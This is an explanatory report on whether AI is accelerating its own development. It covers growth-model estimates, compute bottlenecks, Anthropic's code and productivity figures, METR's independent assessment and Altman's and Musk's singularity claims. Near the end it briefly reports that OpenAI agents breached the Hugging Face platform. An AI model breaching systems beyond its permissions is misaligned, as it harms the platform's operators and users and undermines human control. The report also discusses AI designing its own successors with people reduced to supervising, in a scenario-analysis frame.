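When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected rates of software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured effort by the number of human researchers in each field. Software had probably improved faster than effort had grown, which puts r above 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle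 value of 1.2.

The forecast varies widely across this range of r. If progress starts at a rate of sixfold a year, an r of 0.4 gives only a fourfold improvement in three years. An r of 1.2 makes the equation diverge after 3.3 years, and an r of 3.6 after about nine months. Davidson and Houlden gave full automation about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten.

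Counting researchers is also a crude way to measure effort. Ideas move between fields, so a count of language researchers leaves out the people in computer vision who invented residual connections, which language models now depend on. Leaving out effort makes the estimate of r too high if that effort was growing quickly and too low if it was growing slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues do not assume full automation. They ask whether the loop as it runs now, with people still doing much of the research, is strong enough to sustain its own acceleration. For that, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1:

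- **Return to research.** This is the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency, staff and chips had all roughly tripled each year, so they set it at 1.
- **Effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by Ho and colleagues' method. Its value on this scale is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
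- **Effect of capability on research effort.** Nobody has measured this directly.

The third number would have to be at least 0.15, meaning that each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15 percent. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. For a rough comparison, the paper uses the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. As of early 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold speedup. Over 16 points, a fourfold speedup works out to 9 percent per point, so the paper concludes that the acceleration is not yet sustaining itself.

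Small changes to the inputs could reverse this conclusion. If software improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and effort still triples, the return to research is 1.6 and the threshold falls from 15 percent to a little over 9, almost exactly the 9 percent the paper measured. That measurement is an average, and most of the benefit probably came late. If the speedup went from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, each of those points increased it by about 19 percent.

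Other corrections make the feedback look weaker. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and faster coding does not speed up all of research. Effort may also be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's economists, Whitfill and Cunningham, later described the calibration as "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

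A visible acceleration would not settle the question either, as Burtsev's model showed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The change came before coding agents were widely used and roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

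### Ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad disputed step 5 of Good's argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argued that a claim of accelerating growth over many rounds of improvement needs strong evidence, and that the history of research is mostly evidence against it. Chalmers had defended his premise by arguing that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet helped to invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad answered that such an example shows at most what happens at one level of ability, so it is little evidence about the tenth round of improvement.

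Much of the evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), they calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had fallen in farming and medicine.

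This evidence weakens the runaway forecast less than it first appears to. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. The method described above gives an r of about 5. Ideas about chips became much harder to find, yet if chips had been able to do chip research, the feedback would have been more than strong enough to run away. Whether progress runs away depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find compared with how quickly the number of researchers grows.

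Thorstad also pointed out that exponential growth in computing has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in the ratings of chess programs. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models gained a steady 0.55 units a year, and each 0.55 units corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long, so the same trend is linear on their scale and exponential in time horizon. The feedback loop depends on how much useful research a model can do, which neither scale measures.

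Nobody knows how many good ideas are left in AI. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* uses an imaginary laboratory to explore the possibilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that human researchers make AI about four times as efficient each year, which the essay writes as a gain of 400 percent. With ten times as many researchers, the yearly gain might rise to 4,000 percent, though the essay calls this unlikely. It might instead be 800 percent or only 480 percent. In the worst case, the automated researchers would find only what people would have found, but sooner.

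Some kinds of improvement have a known ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a program uses half of a chip's capacity, engineers can make it at most twice as fast. AI might therefore produce a growth spurt by quickly finding the improvements that are easiest to test, then stall because the remaining parts of the problem have not improved. Cunningham and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI rapidly improves at narrow skills, namely mathematics and algorithm optimization, but not at the messier work that makes up most of the economy.

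### Not enough chips for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its 2024 research computing for experiments and similar work, and only about 10 percent for final training runs. If a company adds a million automated researchers but no chips, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for results.

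How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. In the table, computing stays at 1 while research effort (the amount of thinking that people and AI systems do) increases. The first case is a simple average of the two, so either input can replace the other. The second multiplies the cube root of effort by the two-thirds power of computing. These exponents fit an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. The third is an equally weighted harmonic mean, 2/(1/effort + 1/computing), so a shortage of either input severely limits the result.

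| Research effort | Easy to replace | In between | Hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 4.6 | 1.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 100 | 2.00 |

In the last column, unlimited effort can only double the output of research. The middle column has no such limit, but with computing fixed, two thirds of the research input stops growing, so the loop runs away only if r is above 3. Davidson and Houlden's middle value for r is 1.2, far below that threshold.

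In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which case is realistic, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they measured the total amount of computing, it looked easy to replace with researchers. That measure makes sense if small experiments are good enough. If a company can learn only from experiments nearly as large as its best models, it makes more sense to measure computing against the size of the leading models of the day, and by that measure it looked very hard to replace.

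Calculations about the wider economy depend on a similar assumption. In World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a group of economists estimate that growth would become explosive once 13 percent of tasks were automated. This low figure assumes that the tasks only people can do never hold back the rest. The economists think such bottlenecks are important, but that automation could overcome them if it spread to new tasks quickly enough.

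Eth and Davidson's main reply is that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half the computing, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of that size. The computing figure in the table would then rise above 1, raising the ceiling above 2. But the savings disappear if each new generation of models requires larger experiments.

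Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimated that better algorithms raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms mostly help large models, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would soon run out of useful algorithms to find. But the difference could also have arisen because companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that suited large models. Automated researchers with a fixed supply might look for a different kind of algorithm and find it.

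In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released new figures in the post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that progress in algorithms has been the main source of recent gains in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Outside estimates of training compute had usually been too high.

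Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use pretraining loss as a speed limit for the industry. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese news site IT之家, Kaplan showed that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902), but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored 137, below o3. Kaplan attributed the mismatch to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

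These figures count against the view that AI can advance only through ever larger training runs. They are much weaker evidence that research could speed up without more chips, because they leave out the experiments that came before each training run. Kaplan himself called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert, whose strict definition of recursive self-improvement appeared earlier, accepts that AI is becoming central to building AI. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 post on his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that the loop of AI improving AI loses too much at each step to run away. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, and cites Paul Allen's complexity brake as one reason.

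One of Lambert's reasons is that agents do well when they have a single number to improve. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch program, for example, lets agents run short experiments to lower a model's error on a test. But a model with a better score is not always more useful, and the best researchers get many ideas to work together. Lambert remembers similar hype about automated machine learning when he was a doctoral student, but it never changed his job.

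He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to try the same things. He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law from computer engineering. If a fraction p of a job is done n times as fast, the whole job is done 1/((1 − p) + p/n) times as fast. If AI makes 90 percent of research instantaneous, research as a whole becomes only ten times as fast. If the figure is 50 percent, it becomes twice as fast, as in the last column of the table above.

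The last obstacle Lambert describes is politics inside companies. Leaders have to decide which projects get computing worth billions of dollars, and he doubts that they will leave that decision to AI systems. He considers this obstacle smaller than the others.

An experiment described by Cunningham and colleagues supports Lambert's view on diminishing returns. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 percent of speedup. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. However, the agents' results came from a single run, and the company Prime Intellect has reported that its agents beat a human baseline on NanoGPT with a much larger automated search.

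Amdahl's law limits the speedup only while p, the share of research that AI speeds up, stays the same. In the runaway forecast, p keeps rising because better models take over more of the remaining 10 percent. Lambert's argument therefore depends on there being some part of research that AI cannot do for a long time, and he names judgment and the management of complexity.

Lambert's forecast had an early test in November 2026, when METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, so a single doubling fits his view as well as it fits a runaway loop. Several more doublings without a matching increase in chips or staff would be harder for him to explain.

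### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the judgment that Lambert thinks AI lacks. They used two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One studied the personas that language models take on. The other looked for a way to detect when a model that works on tables is given data unlike its training data. The team gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for the conference.

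The agents did all of the engineering. They read the literature, repaired broken servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of eleven colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents gave up on good ideas too early. Both began with hypotheses much like those of the human researchers, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. When automated reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on in the same direction. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. A run with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all of the same failures.

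Developers might be able to fix this by using an AI referee's verdicts to train better AI researchers, if AI can recognize bad research better than it can produce good research. Each agent was able to send its drafts to a second AI system that acted as a referee. The referee never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the referee had good judgment or would have rejected any paper.

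The study is small, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Anthropic has also released stronger models since then, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. The result is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 could not replace a whole research team, but much weaker evidence about how fast AI can improve. The study's team does not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much on steady work toward goals that a computer can check. In the imaginary laboratory from Hyperdimensional, 800 of the 1,000 researchers look for improvements to existing methods and 200 look for new methods. Agents that could do only the first job would still speed up most of the laboratory's work, at least until those improvements ran out.

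### The missing measurements

AI companies have, or could collect, much of the data that would narrow these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their software is becoming more efficient, since outsiders have had little reliable data on training since 2024. They also want to know how each company divides its research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models. They found no public figures for the share spent on running AI models. They also ask for direct evidence of what AI contributes, such as the share of technical advances that came from AI systems.

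The best test of the computing bottleneck would be for a company to give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more chips and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so the paper suggests companies could start by asking research managers how much more they would get done with twice the staff, with twice the computing, and with both.

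## What Anthropic's figures on AI-written code and research show

In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an article by Favaro and Clark that contains the most detailed public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. It covers who writes the company's code, how much more the staff produce, and how well Claude handles pieces of research. Several caveats are in footnotes, and some change what the numbers mean.

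### Who writes the code

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Merging means adding a finished change to a company's shared code, so the figure excludes drafts and most throwaway scripts. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its coding agent.

Claude probably typed a larger share of the code than Anthropic's measurement shows. Anthropic cannot trace every line to its author, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include files that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders have cited figures of 90 percent or more, but those figures include scripts and experiments.

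The share of code written by AI is much weaker evidence about speed. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research explained that nobody knows how to convert that share into a speedup for engineers. For example, an engineer who dictates every line to an agent has an AI share of 100 percent but may work no faster than before.

Google's share rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent in late 2025 and 75 percent in spring 2026, according to TechSpot. Each company chooses what to count, so the gap between Google's 75 percent and Anthropic's 80 means little, though both shares rose fast. OpenAI's figure, a 100-fold rise in the share of research computing that runs coding models, measures how much the company uses its agents, not how much useful work they do.

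### Eight times as much code

Between April and June 2026, engineers at Anthropic typically merged eight times as many lines of code a day as they had in 2024. Output per person had been flat from 2021 to 2024, so the baseline is steady. But lines of code measure only quantity. An engineer who takes 200 lines to solve a problem that another solves in 50 has produced four times as much code and probably a worse program. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

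AI tends to write long programs. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reanalyzed an experiment from early 2025 in which ten developers did some tasks with AI and some without. They wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI, though with so few developers the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If AI has lengthened Anthropic's code by the same factor, adjusting for length reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold.

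Counting finished changes instead of lines of code also gives a smaller increase. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, from January 2026, reports a 67 percent increase in merged pull requests (sets of changes that engineers submit for merging) per engineer per day. In the last quarter of 2025, lines per person were 2.5 times the old level. If the two figures share a baseline, the average pull request had grown by about half.

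Even so, padding can't explain most of the increase. Kwa notes that output per person rose from 2.5 to 5.8 and then 8 times the baseline in two quarters. Claude already wrote most of the code at the start, and the newer models were not much wordier than the ones they replaced.

Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would probably not have assigned anyone to the work for that long, so the benefit was a more reliable service, which may be worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

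Quality is harder to measure. Anthropic has a Claude model read records of coding sessions and count a session as successful when the agent clearly did what the user wanted without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That rate may be somewhat too high, because engineers don't correct mistakes they overlook. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, but not all agreed.

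### Amdahl's law

Writing code is only part of research, so faster coding speeds up research as a whole by less. Amdahl's law, one of Lambert's objections discussed earlier, gives the size of the effect. The table shows how much faster a whole job goes when AI speeds up part of it and the rest takes as long as before.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Whole job, if that share goes 8 times as fast | Whole job, if that share becomes instantaneous |
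|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.3 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 4.7 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 5.9 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 7.5 times | 100 times |

Favaro and Clark estimate that setting directions is a single-digit percentage of the total work, and quote Edison's remark that genius is 1 percent inspiration and 99 percent perspiration. The limit depends heavily on this percentage, which nobody has measured. It is 11 times if 9 percent of the work is left for people, and 100 times if Edison's 1 percent is.

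The remaining work can also grow. Suppose an engineer used to spend 4 hours of a 40-hour week reading colleagues' code. With eight times as much code, reading it with the same care would take 32 hours. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. When the company ran this reviewer on old changes, the reviewer caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic does not give the number of false alarms, which makes the result hard to judge, since a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all of those bugs.

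Kwa's analysis, by contrast, suggests a larger effect than the table does. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, then even if coding took no time, they could finish at most twice as many projects and so write at most twice as much code. They wrote eight times as much, so they must be putting more code into each project, presumably because it is useful. Under a standard economic formula in which code can partly replace other kinds of work, a researcher's output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

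Kwa settled on an estimate of roughly 2.5 after allowing for AI helping less with the most important code. He assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but concedes that they might be writing extra code because it has become fun. Correcting for long-winded code as well would lower the estimate to about 2. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

### What the staff believe

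In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully.

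METR (2026) concluded that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, gave little evidence about the level of risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

People can also mean different things by "four times". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates several meanings. One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. Another is how much faster everyone would have to work at everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to do equally well without AI. For example, a researcher might use Claude to make twenty charts in an afternoon that might have taken a week by hand. Without Claude, the researcher would have drawn only the two that mattered, so the speedup is large in the first sense and small in the second.

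In the second sense, Redwood guessed that the true figure was about 1.55 times. It also estimated that if labour really went four times as fast and computing stayed the same, research output would be multiplied by 4 to the power 0.55, or about 2.15. Redwood attributes two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so AI as a whole would progress about 1.75 times as fast. The exponent is a judgment, and Redwood considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible.

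### Experiments with a control group

The best reason to distrust the staff's estimates is an experiment that METR ran in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the developers thought it had made them about 20 percent faster.

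METR began a new study in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18 percent for the ten developers who returned from the first study and by 4 percent for the newcomers. Both estimates are also consistent with no effect.

But METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to decline. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates.

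These experiments are good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. They are much weaker evidence of how much it helped at Anthropic in 2026, where the staff had stronger models and probably far more practice with them.

### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives every new model the same speed test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview had made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

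This is the cleanest of Anthropic's comparisons between models, because the task stays the same and the score is based on measured time. The figure of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers have already optimized the code that trains Anthropic's commercial models, so there is much less to gain there. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world speedup. The comparison with people would be more informative if it showed how far a person could get in a week.

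In a more ambitious project, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measures how much of the gap a method recovers between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 points, a method that reached 70 would recover half of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who worked for about a week.

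The agents did have more time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, whereas two people working ordinary hours put in about 80 hours a week. But the agents' computing cost only about $18,000, or $22.50 an hour. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The agents also had a single number to improve, and Lambert expects them to do well at that kind of task. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had no such number, and produced two papers that deserved rejection.

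Anthropic tried to measure judgment more directly. It searched real research sessions from early 2026 for moments when a researcher took an unhelpful direction, and found 129. It then gave Claude models the work up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI's idea or the person's was better. It rated the AI's idea better 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview.

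Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than they do. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the person's next step had been good, and the judge preferred the models only about 20 percent of the time. If sessions consisted only of these two kinds of moment, bad steps would have to make up more than two thirds of the total for Mythos Preview to come out ahead overall. If bad steps made up a tenth, it would win about 24 percent of the time.

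The second test also shows that the judge did not simply favour Claude, although it could still have a smaller bias. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either number alone because all the models faced the same moments. But with 129 moments, chance could shift each percentage by about 8 points in either direction.

### People still close the loop

Favaro and Clark do not think Claude can build its own successor yet, or that it inevitably will. People at Anthropic still choose the problems, decide which results to trust and notice when an approach is a dead end.

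They reply to the objection that this remaining work matters most. They write that ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They say Claude is already good at that, and the speed test and the supervision project support this last claim. The 127 good decisions suggest that in spring 2026 people still had an advantage in choosing what to do next.

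Anthropic describes three possible futures:

- **Progress levels off.** The curves turn out to be S-curves, or chips and electricity run short. Companies still have years of work to do in putting existing models to use.
- **AI does most of the work, and people direct it.** Gains in efficiency compound, and a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.
- **AI designs its own successors.** The speed of progress then depends on computing power and on how fast AI finds ways to use it better. People mostly supervise and check.

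Anthropic considers the first future unlikely because none of the curves it measures has started to flatten. That is a weak reason, since an S-curve looks exponential until it gets close to its ceiling. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to the second future. Even in the third, Favaro and Clark expect much of life to continue at its old pace, because a smarter machine would still have to wait decades to learn a drug's long-term effects.

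People still lead most of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to a newer figure. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that since August 2026, Claude has led 26 percent of this work and taken some part in more than 90 percent. OpenAI has set a target of March 2028 for building an AI researcher that can advance deep learning, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

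### METR looks inside

The most important check on Anthropic's figures is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit, spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data. They saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

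METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch index, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. Its overall estimate was the doubling mentioned earlier, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with a lot of uncertainty.

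AI progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models. METR itself thinks causes other than AI-assisted research probably played a large part in late 2025. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate improvement in messier work. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

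The staff's estimates of their own productivity rose much faster than the pace of progress. In the table, the figure for late 2025 comes from a survey of 132 engineers that O'Reilly describes, and the last two come from informal polls. The polls sampled different groups, so the figures are useful mainly for showing the general trend.

| When | Staff's estimate of their own output | Anthropic's overall pace |
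|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 1.5 times | no estimate |
| March and April 2026 | 4 times | "well short of" doubled, according to Anthropic |
| Mid-2026 | about 6 times | not yet doubled, according to Anthropic |
| October 2026 | about 12 times | about doubled, according to METR |

METR treated the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence, and Redwood's formula gives a rough idea of how much too high it might be. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, it has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under the formula, that would mean AI makes the staff a little less than four times as fast, which is about a third of what they report but still a very large effect.

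The more cautious forecasts were also wrong. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it then observed, or a fortyfold gain, based on the fourfold gain reported at the time. The pace roughly doubled when staff were reporting a twelvefold gain.

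Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies move faster. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models.

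### What Anthropic stands to gain

*When AI builds itself* appeared about a week after Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, as Beatrice Nolan (2026) pointed out in the *Fortune* article *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Investors had just valued the company at $965 billion. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so a report that its engineers produce eight times as much code using Claude Code is good advertising.

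Favaro and Clark also write that they want the world to have a way to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. They expect Anthropic would join a pause if its main rivals verifiably did the same. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of using safety concerns to win rules that hold back its competitors. Anthropic denies this. In February, it dropped its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Jared Kaplan said at the time that stopping while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone.

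These interests are a reason to read the figures carefully, but METR's later findings make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the acceleration. The company also has a reason to report a low number in its formal risk assessments, where its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is a doubling of the pace of progress. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had put research well ahead of where it would otherwise be but had not yet doubled its speed, and that it was less confident than before because its tests had become too easy for the models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

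## Altman and Musk say the singularity is here

Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026 that Claude could not yet build its own successor. A month later, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both said that we are in the singularity. Neither defined the term precisely. Altman's wording had become bolder over about eighteen months, while Musk's had gone back and forth.

### The declarations

On 4 January 2025, Altman posted a half-joking six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side". He then said it was about either the idea that we live in a computer simulation or the impossibility of knowing when the critical moment of the "takeoff" happens, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* (2025). In AI circles, takeoff means the point at which AI starts to improve itself. Rumours then spread that OpenAI had secretly built artificial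 general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. About two weeks after the post, Altman told people to lower their expectations, according to Nolan's *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (2025).

By June 2025 Altman no longer sounded unsure which side of the singularity he was on. His essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." (An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, beyond which nothing can return.) Fortune (2025) reported that some readers wondered what OpenAI had just developed, and others accused Altman of shameless hype.

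In January 2026, Musk used the same image on the podcast Moonshots. He said "We have entered the technological singularity" and called it a point of no return, similar to an event horizon (LaPresse, 2026). He also said that "2026 is the year of the Singularity" (Electrek, 2026). Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said AI could surpass human intelligence as early as 2026 (Umeh, 2026).

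At the end of January, Musk reacted to Moltbook, a new social network where AI agents post messages to one another. When an acquaintance wrote "We're in the singularity", Musk replied "Yeah." That weekend he described Moltbook as "Just the very early stages of the singularity". Moltbook was a poor example. Ma (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that people may have written some of the most sensational posts, or prompted bots to write them.

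Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, was more careful. In a May 2026 keynote at Google's annual developer conference, he said we were in the "foothills of the singularity".

Altman said it most plainly on the Relentless podcast on 25 July 2026. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said. "This is the moment." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" on X around the same time, in reply to a post about recent AI advances. That month, OpenAI agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face. People on both sides of the argument cited the breach, some as a sign of growing autonomy and others as an ordinary security failure.

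Al Jazeera's *Sam Altman says AI has entered ‘singularity’* reports that Altman had predicted in 2025 that AI would surpass human intelligence across the board by 2030. Musk, at Davos, also put that event in the future. So both men use "singularity" for a period that begins before machines overtake people, whereas Good and Vinge describe it as a result of machines overtaking people. The claim that the singularity has arrived is much easier to satisfy in Altman and Musk's sense, because it doesn't require machines to have surpassed people yet.

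### What "The Gentle Singularity" predicts

Altman's essay never defines the singularity. It comes closest when it describes how the singularity feels, saying that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the minimum everyone expects. In his example, people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, and soon they ask when it will write a beautiful novel. He writes that the singularity "happens bit by bit" along one smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Anil Seth's warning about such curves, mentioned earlier, applies here.

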